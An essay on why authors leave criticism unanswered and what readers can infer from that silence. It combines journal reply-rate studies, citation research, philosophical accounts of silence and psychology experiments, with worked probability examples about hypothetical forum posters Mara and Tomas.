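### Would cheaper criticism help?

Suppose Mara still needs 75 minutes per reply and can spare five hours a week, so she can answer at most four substantive objections a week. If AI makes criticism so easy that she gets 12, eight will go unanswered every week. She could keep up again if AI also cut her time per reply to 25 minutes, or if she had already dealt with eight of the 12 in response to criticism of her drafts. So criticism should shorten the queue of unanswered objections if it arrives before publication, but afterwards it will lengthen the queue unless replying speeds up just as much.

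There are some signs of the second effect. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) reported a growing number of posts and comments that seemed to be at least partly written by AI. Moderators can reject the worst, but a weak objection in fluent prose still takes an author time to read. Nobody has measured whether authors now answer a smaller share of their critics.

AI might be more useful for searching old threads. It could look for objections that an author never answered, then search the author's later posts, papers and interviews for anything that addresses them. This is tedious for a person, but a reader could easily check the results by following each link to see whether the passage answers the objection. No one appears to have announced a tool that does this for either site.

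## What journals show about authors who do not answer critics

Nobody has published reply rates for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, but researchers have counted authors' replies in scientific journals several times. Most looked at medical journals, which print many letters from readers. The rates vary widely between journals, and much of the difference seems to come from what editors do.

### How often authors reply

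The rapid responses section of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, is the closest thing in a journal to a comment thread. Anyone can submit a comment to appear online with an article. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues looked for substantive criticism of 350 research papers that the journal had published between October 2005 and September 2007. They counted criticism as substantive if it raised a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. They found such criticism for 105 papers (30%), and the authors had replied in 47 of those cases (45%). Given the sample size, the true reply rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 54%.

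Two editors also rated each criticism as minor, moderate or major. The average was 2.2 both for papers whose authors replied and for papers whose authors did not. Authors were therefore no more or less likely to answer the most serious criticisms than the others. The ratings don't show which critics were right.

*Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* (Schriger and Altman, 2010), an editorial about the study, says that the few earlier studies had also found criticism after publication to be inadequate. The journal's publisher now tells authors, in BMJ's *Rapid responses*, that they have an "academic duty" to answer substantive criticism and that it expects them to post a reply. Someone would have to repeat the count to find out whether this has helped.

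Letters that a journal prints get more replies. In *The role of correspondence sections in post-publication peer review*, von Elm, Wandel and Jüni (2009) collected letters about earlier articles in leading general medical journals. They then checked whether PubMed, a database of medical papers, linked each letter to a reply from the article's authors. It did so for 47% of 3,031 letters in 2002 and 63% of 1,947 letters in 2007. These totals are too low, because replies in the *BMJ* usually arrived after its editors had chosen the letters for print, and the database missed them. Without the *BMJ*, the rates are 59% and 76%. The other journals differed widely:

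| Journal | Letters in 2007 | Answered in 2002 | Answered in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 230 | 78% | 99% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 637 | 71% | 96% |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 103 | 73% | 83% |
| *Archives of Internal Medicine* | 81 | 51% | 72% |
| *The Lancet* | 404 | 39% | 45% |
| *CMAJ* | 109 | 62% | 44% |
| *PLoS Medicine* | 46 | Not yet founded | 33% |

Authors reply to critics about twice as often in *JAMA* as in *The Lancet*, and the difference probably has more to do with the journals than with how conscientious their authors are. Von Elm and colleagues suspected that some journals actively seek replies and others do not. The rise in *JAMA*'s reply rate from 78% to 99% in five years also looks more like a change in what its editors do than a change in its authors. But editors could get the same result by printing only the letters that authors had agreed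 to answer, and we can't tell from the counts whether they did this or sought more replies.

Besides surveying journal policies, Hardwicke and colleagues examined a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all in journals that accepted criticism. Only 39 of the articles had a published critique linked to them. There were 58 critiques in total, and authors replied to 44 (76%). They replied more often to letters and commentaries than to comments posted on the journal's website.

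Authors seem to reply much less often on a comment site with no journal behind it. PubMed Commons, which closed in 2018 because few people used it, displayed readers' comments under the abstracts in PubMed. In *A Cross-sectional Study of Commenters and Commenting in PubMed, 2014 to 2016*, Vaught, Jordan and Bastian counted 953 comments from the second half of 2016. Authors wrote 71 as replies and 109 for other reasons. Other people wrote the remaining 773, about eleven for every reply from an author. Many of those 773 may not have been criticisms, so the ratio doesn't measure how often authors answered objections.

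PubPeer is a site where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. In *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, written for a 2026 conference, Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi collected 8,121 cases between 2013 and 2025 in which an author responded to the first comment in a PubPeer thread. Some authors only acknowledged the comment, some denied that it was relevant, and some addressed the criticism constructively. Because the collection contains only authors who responded, it can't show how many stayed silent.

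Criticism before publication gets far more attention. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examined reviewers' comments on manuscripts that journals later accepted. About 1,320 comments called for a response. Authors changed the manuscript for 82% of them and usually gave a reason when they didn't, so they dealt with roughly 96%. An author who ignores a reviewer risks rejection, so an editor can apparently get a response to almost any comment. Even so, authors preferred changes that took less work. They changed the manuscript for 92% of the comments about writing, but for only 37% of the requests for different or additional analyses.

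### The critics nobody counts

The figures for printed letters all leave out letters that journals rejected. Von Elm and colleagues began their study after a journal twice rejected their letter questioning the statistics in a paper that linked a sport to cancer. One reviewer argued that printing the letter would revive the press attention the paper had received. Von Elm's group then wrote to the paper's authors, who replied by email but did not address the group's specific concerns. Their objection was unanswered by the definition used here, but no count of published letters would include it.

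Online criticism can drop out of the record too. Von Elm and colleagues noted that the *BMJ* printed only a minority of its electronic responses. Anyone could read the rest on the journal's website, but literature databases did not index them properly.

Journal rules also keep critiques out. Hardwicke and colleagues found that all 15 leading clinical medicine journals they examined accepted critiques, but only two of the 15 mathematics journals did. The medical journals also set the strictest limits on length and time. *The Lancet*, for example, gave critics 250 words and two weeks. Of the 123 journals that accepted no critiques, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication. Douglas Altman, a medical statistician, compared such deadlines to a "statute of limitations" that protects authors after a short period, and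 repeated the complaint in *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (Altman, 2005).

Readers learn very little from the absence of published criticism of a journal article. Perhaps nobody found a flaw, or perhaps someone found one in the fourth week, too late for the journal to publish the criticism.

### What the replies contained

A reply rate does not distinguish evasions from careful answers. In Hardwicke and colleagues' sample, authors asserted in 41 of the 44 replies that their paper's main claims were unchanged. Four replies included new analyses and two included new data. Only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. The authors may often have been right to maintain their claims, since the typical critique was about 250 words and few included new evidence. Hardwicke and colleagues did not try to judge whether they were right.

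Gøtzsche and colleagues asked two editors and the critics to rate how adequate authors' replies were. On a scale where a higher score meant a less adequate reply, the editors gave an average of 1.4 and the critics 2.3. Neither group's ratings showed a link between how severe a criticism was and how well the author answered it. Labels on forum threads could also depend on who assigns them. Tomas would probably score Mara's reply more harshly than a bystander would. He might be biased, but he also knows best what he meant by his criticism.

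Criticism is easier to judge when somebody can check it against a document. Researchers who run a medical trial are supposed to state in advance which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. A team led by Ben Goldacre compared these plans with the published results in five leading journals, found 58 trials that had not reported their outcomes correctly, and sent a correction letter about each one. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 letters it received, mostly with replies from the trials' authors. In *COMPare*, the project's account of how the journals behaved, the team judged that most of these replies misunderstood the rules on reporting outcomes. A companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), *COMPare*, analysed the replies and found diversions, personal attacks and factual errors.

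A weakness of this evidence is that the critics judged the replies to their own criticism. But anyone can compare a trial's plan with its results, while no record shows whether evolution is a good model of how developers train an AI. If authors can miss the point of a complaint this simple, replies to philosophical objections deserve at least as careful a reading.

*Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns* describes a 2002 *JAMA* paper by Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Horton compared the recommendations in letters his journal had published about three high blood pressure trials with later guidelines for doctors. The trials' authors had left much of the criticism unanswered, and the guidelines left out important weaknesses that the letters had pointed out. Three trials on one subject are a small sample, but a doctor who followed those guidelines would have relied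 on the trials without hearing the objections or having a reason to look for them.

### Citations after a rebuttal

The best-known study of how rebuttals affect a paper's standing, Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011), examined seven fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011). Other papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), an average of 426 citations per original and about 13 per rebuttal. The originals received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

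Banobi and colleagues also scored how far each citing paper accepted the original, with five meaning full support and three meaning neutrality. Papers that cited only the original tended to support it fully. Those that also cited a rebuttal were neutral on average, although every rebuttal argued that the original had misinterpreted its data. About 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal interpreted the rebuttal as supporting the original. Rebuttals may have influenced the few scientists who found them, but those scientists may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

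Seven papers can't settle the matter, and comparing famous papers with their critics is skewed because critics write about papers that people are reading. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) looked at formal comments in 13 publications and found that many of each journal's most cited papers had drawn one, but this doesn't show that criticism makes papers popular.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, dealt with the problem by pairing each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field. The two had appeared at about the same time and had a similar number of citations when the critical letter came out. The study used more than 3,000 such letters from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and a group of physics journals, and compared how fast the paired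 papers gained citations over the next three years. In four of the five groups of journals there was no significant difference. In the fifth, the less prominent physics journals, the criticised papers gained citations very slightly faster, though this may be chance. The study found no clear effect on the criticised authors' careers either.

Chen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that few people see the letters. In the first years after a letter came out, only about 10% of the papers that cited the criticized article also cited the letter when the article was in a general journal. For physics journals it was about 15%, and both shares then fell. The papers that cited both were usually on topics close to the original, which suggests that specialists knew about the criticism and researchers working further from the topic did not. But a researcher could also read a letter, find it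 unconvincing and not mention it. The authors' replies attracted even less attention than the letters, so many later readers probably didn't know whether an author had replied.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an author's silence, since they compare criticised papers with uncriticised ones. Citations are also a crude measure of a paper's standing. A 2006 paper by Worm and colleagues became notorious for projecting that all ocean fisheries would collapse by 2048. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection, while 40% referred to its work on biodiversity and the benefits ecosystems provide. A paper can therefore keep collecting citations after most scientists have stopped repeating the claim its critics attacked, so finding out whether people still believe that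 claim requires reading what they wrote about it.

### Machine learning and the proposed critiques track

Machine learning is much closer to alignment research than fisheries research is, and its researchers publish mainly at conferences. Conferences have reviewers, but after a conference ends there is usually nobody to print a correction, withdraw a paper or ask the authors to answer a critic. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the big machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track to fill this gap.

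Schaeffer and colleagues take one example from work on training AI to follow human preferences. A simple way to get a better answer from a language model is to sample several and keep the one that scores highest. An influential OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model's behavior from where it started, and other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimized too hard for a flawed score. Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, often well above the true value. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the earlier results still hold after the correction.

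Another example is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. Nearly 14,000 papers have cited the original paper, but its second author has said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered around the internet. Critiques in respectable but smaller publications don't necessarily get more attention. The journal *Distill* published a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI, and the critique has 2% as many citations as the paper.

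Reviewers for the proposed track would reject quibbles and check whether the criticised authors knew about the objections and had a proper chance to respond. Those authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues also released a sample submission in which they argued that the evidence in a paper chosen for an oral presentation at a 2025 conference did not support the paper's central claim.

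Schaeffer and colleagues discuss several objections to a special track for refutations. Some important refutations already get into the main program, a special track might attract personal feuds, and a refutation can itself be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial examples found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues expect careful reviewing to catch most such errors, which is optimistic, since they also argue that conference reviewing often lets flawed papers through. Reviewers may well do better when they check one claim instead of a whole paper, but that needs testing, and the proposal does suggest starting with a pilot. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their case rests on anecdotes. It is unclear whether any conference had adopted the idea by late 2026.

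Some conferences allow public comments through OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and their reviews. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 people, a few of whom remarked on these comments. Two pointed out that there is no other clear way to raise a problem with an accepted conference paper. Critics of public comments mostly worried about anonymity, which lets authors praise their own work and rivals attack it.

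Schaeffer and colleagues have little faith in blogs and social media, where they think an author's reach can matter more than being right. This criticism presumably applies to LessWrong too, but the site keeps a post and its comments together, whereas most conferences do not keep papers together with critiques of them.

### What carries over to the forums

The *BMJ*'s 45% is probably the most relevant number, because it comes from online comments that almost anyone could write. The share of substantive objections that authors answer on LessWrong could be higher or lower. They get a notification when someone comments, and many enjoy arguing, which should raise the rate. But a *BMJ* paper usually has several authors to share the work and affects their careers, while a LessWrong post may be one person's rough draft. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

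Professional scientists often leave serious criticism unanswered, even when writing in a leading medical journal about research that affects patients. That much seems to carry over to the forums, so silence there doesn't need an explanation specific to rationalists, karma or AI.

The highest reply rates probably don't carry over to the forums. Letters at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were short and had been through an editor. A critic with 175 words has room for one or two points, which the author can answer in an evening. At Habryka's effort ratio of five, an author would have much more work answering a 2,000-word comment. Another reader can publicly ask for a reply, as SoerenMind did, but an author can ignore a stranger more easily than an editor.

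There is more reason to hope that authors will change their minds. Correcting a journal article is slow and embarrassing, and few authors do it. A LessWrong author can add a note to a post in a minute, as Pope did after Yudkowsky told him he had misunderstood the podcast. If Mara presented her experiment as a draft, she would also lose less by admitting that Tomas was right. But this argument applies best to tentative posts and is weaker when an author has built years of work on a claim.

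The citation studies apply to some kinds of criticism better than others. If letters have no effect because readers never see them, a comment directly below a post should have more effect, at least on people who read that far. A reply post is more like a letter to a journal, since readers of the original can easily miss it. Even a prominent comment can't reach people who know a claim only from a podcast, a summary or another post that links to it, and these people may be most of the audience for a well-known idea in alignment.

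## What silence shows about a claim, and what readers take it to show

When a reader finds Tomas's objection to Mara's post unanswered, Mara's silence is hard to interpret. According to a remark quoted in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Habryka believes that many readers, perhaps most, take a missing reply as some kind of admission of error. Whether they are right to do so depends on what Mara would have done if Tomas had been wrong.

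### When silence counts against a claim

Silence is evidence for an objection only if the author is more likely to stay silent when the objection is sound than when it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if the objection is sound, divided by the probability if it is unsound. At a ratio of 1, silence is not evidence either way, and below 1 it is evidence against the objection.

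Suppose a reader can't tell whether Tomas is right and gives him even odds. If he is right, the reader would give Mara's claim a 0.4 chance of being true, since written reasoning might expose deceptive AI systems even if her experiment doesn't show it. If he is wrong, the reader would give it 0.8. Before considering the silence, the reader should therefore give the claim a 0.60 chance. The table shows how the silence should affect that estimate for three kinds of author. The numbers are invented for illustration.

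| The author's habit | Chance of silence if the objection is sound | Chance of silence if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Claim after silence | Claim after a reply, before reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually replies | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Rarely replies | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Ignores mainly weak objections | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The first author answers most comments, and when she doesn't, it is often because she has no good answer. Her silence therefore raises the odds that the objection is sound from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. The claim has a probability of 0.4 if the objection is sound and 0.8 if it isn't, so its overall probability is now 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.50.

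The second author ignores nearly all objections, leaving 92 of 100 sound ones and 88 of 100 unsound ones unanswered. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an objection is sound from his failure to answer it. Yudkowsky is probably closer to this author than to the first, because he has answered only a small fraction of the comments he receives.

The third author reserves her replies for objections that worry her. She ignores nearly all the weak ones, and she also leaves many sound ones unanswered because good answers take work. Since she is more likely to ignore a weak objection than a sound one, her silence is slight evidence for her claim.

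The last column follows from the others. If silence lowers the reader's confidence in the claim, a reply raises it, because the two possibilities must average out to the 0.60 the reader started with. For the third author, a reply lowers confidence, since she seldom replies unless she is worried. The last column applies only until the reader reads the reply and can judge its contents.

### Setting the numbers

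To fill in the table for a real author, a reader would need to know how often that author had answered objections of similar length and seriousness, and which of those objections turned out to be sound. The reader could work out how often the author replied in an afternoon, using the author's user page. Finding out which objections were sound is much harder, because people usually still disagree about who was right, so the best threads to check are old ones on questions that have since been settled.

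The closest thing to real data is the count at the *BMJ*, where editors rated the criticisms authors answered and those they ignored as equally severe on average. If severity is a fair stand-in for soundness, the ratio there was close to 1.

Most readers know nothing about an author's habits. If a reader thinks Mara is equally likely to be any of the three authors, the chance of silence averages about 0.66 if the objection is sound and 0.64 if it is not. The ratio is 1.02, so the probability of the claim stays at 0.60. Only a reader who knows something about Mara is justified in concluding from her silence that she has no answer.

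In these cases, even a very telling silence can't lower the claim's probability below 0.4, because that is its probability when the objection is certainly sound. The objection usually lowers the probability more than the silence does. A reader who gave the claim 0.8 before reading Tomas's comment would drop to 0.6 after reading it and, with the first author, to 0.5 after seeing that nobody answered it.

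The silence matters even less to a reader who has worked through the objection. Someone who is already 90% sure that Tomas is right gives the claim a probability of 0.44, and the first author's silence lowers it only to 0.41. Silence therefore matters most to readers who can't judge the argument themselves, and they will also struggle to tell which of an author's past critics were right.

### Can a norm change what silence means?

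One LessWrong user suggested that the site's culture could let authors ignore a criticism without penalty, but accepted that silence would still be noisy evidence that the author had no good answer that was practical or pleasant to write. Davis makes a similar point more sharply in the *Comment*. An author may not answer a question because it wasn't worth the time, the notification went astray, or the author has died. But how likely these explanations are, compared with the author being unable to answer, is a matter of fact. A norm against treating silence as evidence of inability would therefore require readers to believe something false.

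Davis is right that nobody can settle this by decree, but a norm can change how authors behave, and therefore how much their silence shows. If everyone on the site felt free to ignore comments, more authors with good answers would stay silent, and the ratio would move towards 1. If everyone felt bound to reply, silence would be rarer and would look worse.

### What makes silence more or less telling

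The most useful thing to find out is whether the author saw the objection. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Mara had stopped reading the comments before Tomas wrote his, and that otherwise she behaves like the author who usually replies. If she had stopped reading, she would be silent whether he was right or not. The chance of silence is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78 if the objection is sound, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.66 if it is unsound. Silence is only about 1.2 times as likely when the objection is sound, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.58.

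Now suppose the reader notices that, an hour after Tomas posted, Mara thanked someone for a friendly comment just below his. She was evidently reading the thread, so the ratio goes back up to 3 and the claim's probability falls to 0.50. A reply to an easier comment in the same thread is probably the strongest evidence a reader can get without asking her. This evidence is weaker if she replies only to friends, or if she replied from her notifications without opening the page.

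If readers ask again, the author is less likely to have missed the question, but they shouldn't multiply the odds by three for each silence, because one cause may explain them all. With the numbers above, three ignored requests would bring the probability of the claim back up to 0.59, because somebody who usually replies would seldom ignore three in a row, so Mara has most likely left. Repeated requests strengthen the inference when readers know the author is around, for example from her posts elsewhere on the site that week. Even then, she may have decided once that the point wasn't worth her time and stuck to that.

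What silence shows also depends on how much work an answer would take. An author who has an example ready can type it in a minute, so lack of time is a poor explanation for ignoring a request for one, though a much better explanation for ignoring a 2,000-word critique. Achmiz once wrote that readers should take an author who ignores simple requests for clarification to be ignorant. This is partly right, but too strong as a general rule, for the reasons on Davis's list.

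An author's silence is weak grounds for any inference when the objection came three years after the post or after the author left the site, since the author may never have seen it. Silence can also be weak evidence when a ban prevents someone from replying. Achmiz used his own page on LessWrong to note that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of, and Davis thought this reasonable because readers might otherwise have inferred that Achmiz's position was weak.

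An author can also make silence much weaker evidence by announcing in advance that they will limit their replies. Habryka said he did not want to spend more than ten hours answering comments on the ban of Achmiz, so any given critique was likely to go unanswered whether or not it was right. Davis accepted this and told readers not to conclude that the *Comment* was correct just because Habryka might not reply to it. Silence is still some evidence after such an announcement, because an author with ten hours can choose which critics to answer. Bensinger's warning to readers who had begun to draw conclusions from MIRI's silence on takeoff worked in a similar way, but it came after more than a year.

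### Goldberg: silence as acceptance

Philosophers have mostly discussed silence in face-to-face conversation. If someone at dinner remarks that the bridge is closed and you say nothing, the others will probably assume you accept it. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction* that they have a default entitlement to assume this, which holds unless something defeats it.

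Goldberg's first reason is that people do treat silence as acceptance, and have long said so. His second comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity. Someone who silently rejects what you say is being uncooperative, because you may come away with a false belief about their reaction, and perhaps about the bridge too. People are therefore under pressure to speak up when they disagree, and others can rely on them to do so. The entitlement does not hold if the exchange was not a cooperative conversation, or if something else explains the silence better.

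According to Klieber's *Conversational silence reconsidered* (2024), Goldberg held in a 2020 book that silent people usually don't intend to communicate anything, but should foresee that others will infer acceptance. In a 2022 talk, *When Silence "Speaks"*, Goldberg distinguished this view from the idea that silence hints at acceptance, as "it's getting late" hints that the guests should leave.

A forum thread satisfies few of these conditions. Goldberg's rule applies when the silent person has observed the assertion. People at a dinner table can see who is listening, but forum readers can't see whether Mara read Tomas's comment. Also, if 1,000 people read both the post and the comment and write nothing, the rule would by default count all of them as accepting both Mara's conclusion and the claim that her experiment is weak evidence for it. Some may well think both, but it would be strange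 to presume that they all do.

The rule works better once Mara has joined the thread. If she and Tomas have exchanged four comments and she stops just after his best point, the exchange is much more like a conversation, and he has some reason to think she has conceded. Even then, her silence is evidence only of what she accepts, not of whether Tomas is right. She might have given in to a bad argument because she was tired of it, or still privately reject a good one.

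### Lackey: too many reasons for silence

In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), Jennifer Lackey rejects Goldberg's rule, arguing that people constantly stay silent for reasons unrelated to agreement. Others will listen to only so many objections from one person, so a colleague at a department meeting saves hers for what matters most, and a friend lets things pass on social media to avoid becoming the person who always quibbles. A prisoner may not dare to contradict a guard. Some people are shy, and in some cultures silence can express either agreement or disagreement, and even native speakers confuse the two. Often people are tired or thinking about a sick relative.

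Goldberg could treat all of these as exceptions that defeat the default. Lackey replies that exceptions should be unusual, and these occur in nearly every conversation. Worse, the listener usually can't tell which reason applies. Lackey says she can hardly tell when members of her own family are preoccupied. She also doubts Goldberg's evidence that people treat silence as acceptance. When Martin Luther King said that there comes a time when silence is betrayal, he was urging Americans to speak out about the Vietnam War. He wouldn't have needed to if people already spoke up whenever they disagreed.

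Goldberg answers the argument about power in a chapter called *Silence Misinterpreted*. Oppressed people are often silent without agreeing, and Goldberg thinks the default helps explain what is wrong with this, since part of the harm to them is that others take their silence for consent. Tanesini objects in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* that conversational norms of this kind help to silence people, and that theories which assume cooperative speakers overlook differences in power. In *Eloquent Silences*, Tanesini argues that people who use silence to communicate are usually not expressing acceptance, and are often signalling that something has gone wrong with the conversation.

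Lackey was writing about listeners who don't challenge a speaker, so some of the points about power are harder to apply to Mara, a speaker who doesn't answer a challenge. A famous author has little to fear from an unknown critic, though a newcomer might well be intimidated when a moderator objects to their first post. The points about time and attention apply to both listeners and speakers. So does Tanesini's suggestion about protest, since an author may stay silent when a critic is rude to avoid appearing to approve.

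Lackey's strongest argument is that people stay silent for many different reasons, which others can't see. In the calculation for a reader who doesn't know which of the three authors Mara is, the authors' different habits nearly cancel out, so her silence is weak evidence. But Lackey's doubt is about whether anyone can *in general* assume anything from silence. For a reader who has looked through Mara's old threads and knows that she answers nearly everyone, and that she was active in this thread, the inference may be reasonable.

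### Johnson: the unfinished argument

Ralph Johnson, a philosopher who studies argument, offers a way to avoid guessing why an author hasn't replied. In his view, a complete argument has a core of reasons and a conclusion, plus a "dialectical tier" in which the arguer addresses known objections and rival positions. He considers an argument without that tier unfinished, however good its core is.

On this view, it hardly matters why Mara was silent. She may be ill, busy or no longer online, but her argument still lacks an answer to Tomas. This view suits a forum, where readers can judge only what is on the page. It also explains why a post's standing can change after publication. A post that answered every known objection in March may be incomplete by April because someone has thought of a new one.

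One difficulty is that an answer to an objection is itself an argument that someone can object to, so an author could go on forever without a rule about which objections need an answer. If Mara receives twelve critical comments and only three are substantive, leaving the other nine unanswered should not make her argument count as unfinished. It is also unclear whether someone other than the author can supply the answers. Johnson places the duty on the arguer, but a good answer from Ines is just as useful to a reader who wants to know whether written reasoning exposes deception.

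An unfinished argument also doesn't make its conclusion improbable. Mara's claim could be true even if she never replies to Tomas, and a bad reply might formally complete her argument without improving it. Johnson's standard is more useful for deciding whether a post is ready to cite in support of another claim. Anyone who wants to build on Mara's result can reasonably ask that someone, not necessarily Mara, answer Tomas first.

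### Experiments on unanswered misinformation

These arguments concern what readers should conclude from silence. Psychologists have tested what people actually conclude by showing them an accusation or criticism and then different responses to it. None of the experiments below used a research forum, and they differ from such a forum in important ways.

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt ran six online experiments, five about vaccination and one about climate change, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a discussion in which a speaker denied the scientific evidence, for example by arguing that people can't be expected to take a vaccine until it is 100% safe. In some versions, nobody answered the speaker. In others, an advocate for science gave the facts about the vaccine's safety, pointed out that the speaker was demanding the impossible,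 since not even aspirin is 100% safe, or did both. The psychologists measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

The speaker did the most damage when nobody answered. When an advocate was present, attitudes held up better by about 0.49 standard deviations and intentions by about 0.57. (If two groups differ by half a standard deviation, the average person in the higher group scores above roughly 69% of the lower group.) Giving the facts and exposing the speaker's misleading technique each helped by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, with no clear benefit from doing both. Answering did not backfire, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, people usually ended up more negative than they had started, even with an advocate present.

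This gives authors a reason to answer objections they think are bad. People in these experiments moved towards the speaker's view even though he was wrong. The answer didn't have to come from any particular person, so a reply from Ines might work as well as one from Mara.

The experiments don't show that participants inferred anything from silence. When no advocate appeared, participants may not have known that anyone was supposed to answer. They also didn't hear the counterarguments, which alone could explain why the speaker influenced them more. On a forum, readers of an unanswered critique don't get the author's arguments either, but they may also wonder why the author didn't offer any. Objections on the forums are also often good. If unanswered objections persuade people whether or not they are sound, the same reaction that misleads people about vaccines could help them judge a flawed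 alignment post correctly.

### Experiments on refusing to comment

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, came closer to studying silence as a signal. They examined what they called reticence, in which an accused person says they can't or won't confirm or deny the accusation. In the first of two studies, 102 graduate business students watched a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The interviewer mentioned a rumor that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in her last job, either deliberately or because she didn't know the tax code well enough. The applicant then apologized, denied it or declined to comment.

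In the second study, 241 undergraduates in Singapore followed news reports about a chief executive who had persuaded his staff to accept a 10% pay cut by promising to take one himself. Anonymous sources then said he had received the money after all. In one version, they said he had known this would happen when he made the promise, and in the other, that he had not. The table gives the average ratings of the accused person's integrity (higher is better).

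| Accusation | Apology | Denial | Refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant did it deliberately | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Executive did it deliberately | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Applicant lacked knowledge | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Executive lacked knowledge | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

People accused of dishonesty did best to deny it, and people accused of ignorance did best to apologize. Refusing to comment was never the best choice. Ferrin and colleagues had predicted this, partly from research suggesting that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and discard it only if they have the time and motivation. On this account, people believe an accusation at first, and a refusal to comment gives them no reason to discard it. In a pilot study with 36 other students, the unproven accusation of deliberate wrongdoing alone lowered the applicant's integrity rating from 4.93 to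 2.93, before she responded.

The pattern was less consistent on other measures. When the executive was said to have acted deliberately, participants were about as willing to rely on him after he refused to comment (2.82) as after he denied the allegation (2.83). When the applicant was said to have lacked knowledge, the differences in willingness to hire her were small enough to be due to chance.

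Most objections on a research forum are closer to an accusation of ignorance than to one of dishonesty. Tomas thinks Mara overlooked something, not that she lied. If the results carry over, she would earn the most trust by conceding, and declining to comment would help her no more than denying the problem.

But participants were rating a person's character, and Mara's readers mainly want to know whether her claim is true. The applicant and the executive also refused to comment, which is different from saying nothing. The applicant said the matter was complicated and confidential and assured the interviewer that the firm would have no concerns about her, while the executive cited legal issues. Both had evidently heard the accusation, but readers often can't assume that an author has seen a critique. The studies are therefore better evidence about an author who writes "I'm not going to respond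 to this" than about one who never appears in the thread.

### Experiments on scientists and their critics

A more recent set of five experiments, with 2,420 participants, used a situation closer to research. Americans read a made-up news article in which a scientist had failed to reproduce a professor's finding. Depending on the version, the professor admitted being wrong, maintained that the effect was real, or said "I have no comment regarding the replication study." In the first two experiments, which measured trust, participants rated the professor who admitted the error as more trustworthy than the one who defended the finding or the one who declined to comment. Their trust in science in general did not clearly differ across the three versions.

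Scientists seem to react in much the same way. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015), 281 published scientists considered a similar situation and thought better of a researcher who admitted the error than of one who did not. A separate survey of researchers, students and the public found that a scientist's reputation depended more on how they responded to a replication than on whether the original result was true. However, in an earlier experiment, readers rated a science blogger as less expert after the blogger admitted a mistake in a post.

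In the news articles, the professor who stood firm gave no argument, saying only that he was unsure about the new study and still believed in the effect. Authors on LessWrong are usually choosing between silence and a reasoned defence, and participants never saw a reasoned defence. Participants also had strong grounds for thinking the professor was wrong, because an independent scientist had tested the finding. Admitting an error that the evidence has already exposed may look better than conceding a point still in dispute.

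None of these experiments varied whether the criticism was correct, so they can't show whether silence leads readers closer to the truth or further from it. Researchers could easily test this by showing people familiar with AI a real post with either a sound or a flawed objection, followed by the author's reply or by nothing, and asking how likely the post's main claim is to be true. They could tell some participants that the author answers nearly everyone and others that the author hardly ever replies. If both groups reacted to silence in the same way, they would be misreading it.

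### Readers who see only the post

Everyone in all these experiments saw the criticism, but many people who read a forum post never see the criticism of it. Suppose 1,000 people read Mara's post and 200 of them also read Tomas's comment. The 800 who read only the post give her claim a probability of 0.80. The other 200 know that she usually replies, and they give it 0.50 after finding no answer, so the average across all readers is 0.74. If those 200 had considered only the objection and ignored the silence, they would have given the claim 0.60, and the average would have been 0.76. The silence therefore lowers the average by only 0.02, even though it is strong evidence and everyone who sees it reasons correctly.

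The claim's standing among people who cite it could fall further if the people who read the comments also write the follow-up posts, or less if those who cite it are like the scientists who cite a criticised paper and seldom mention the criticism.

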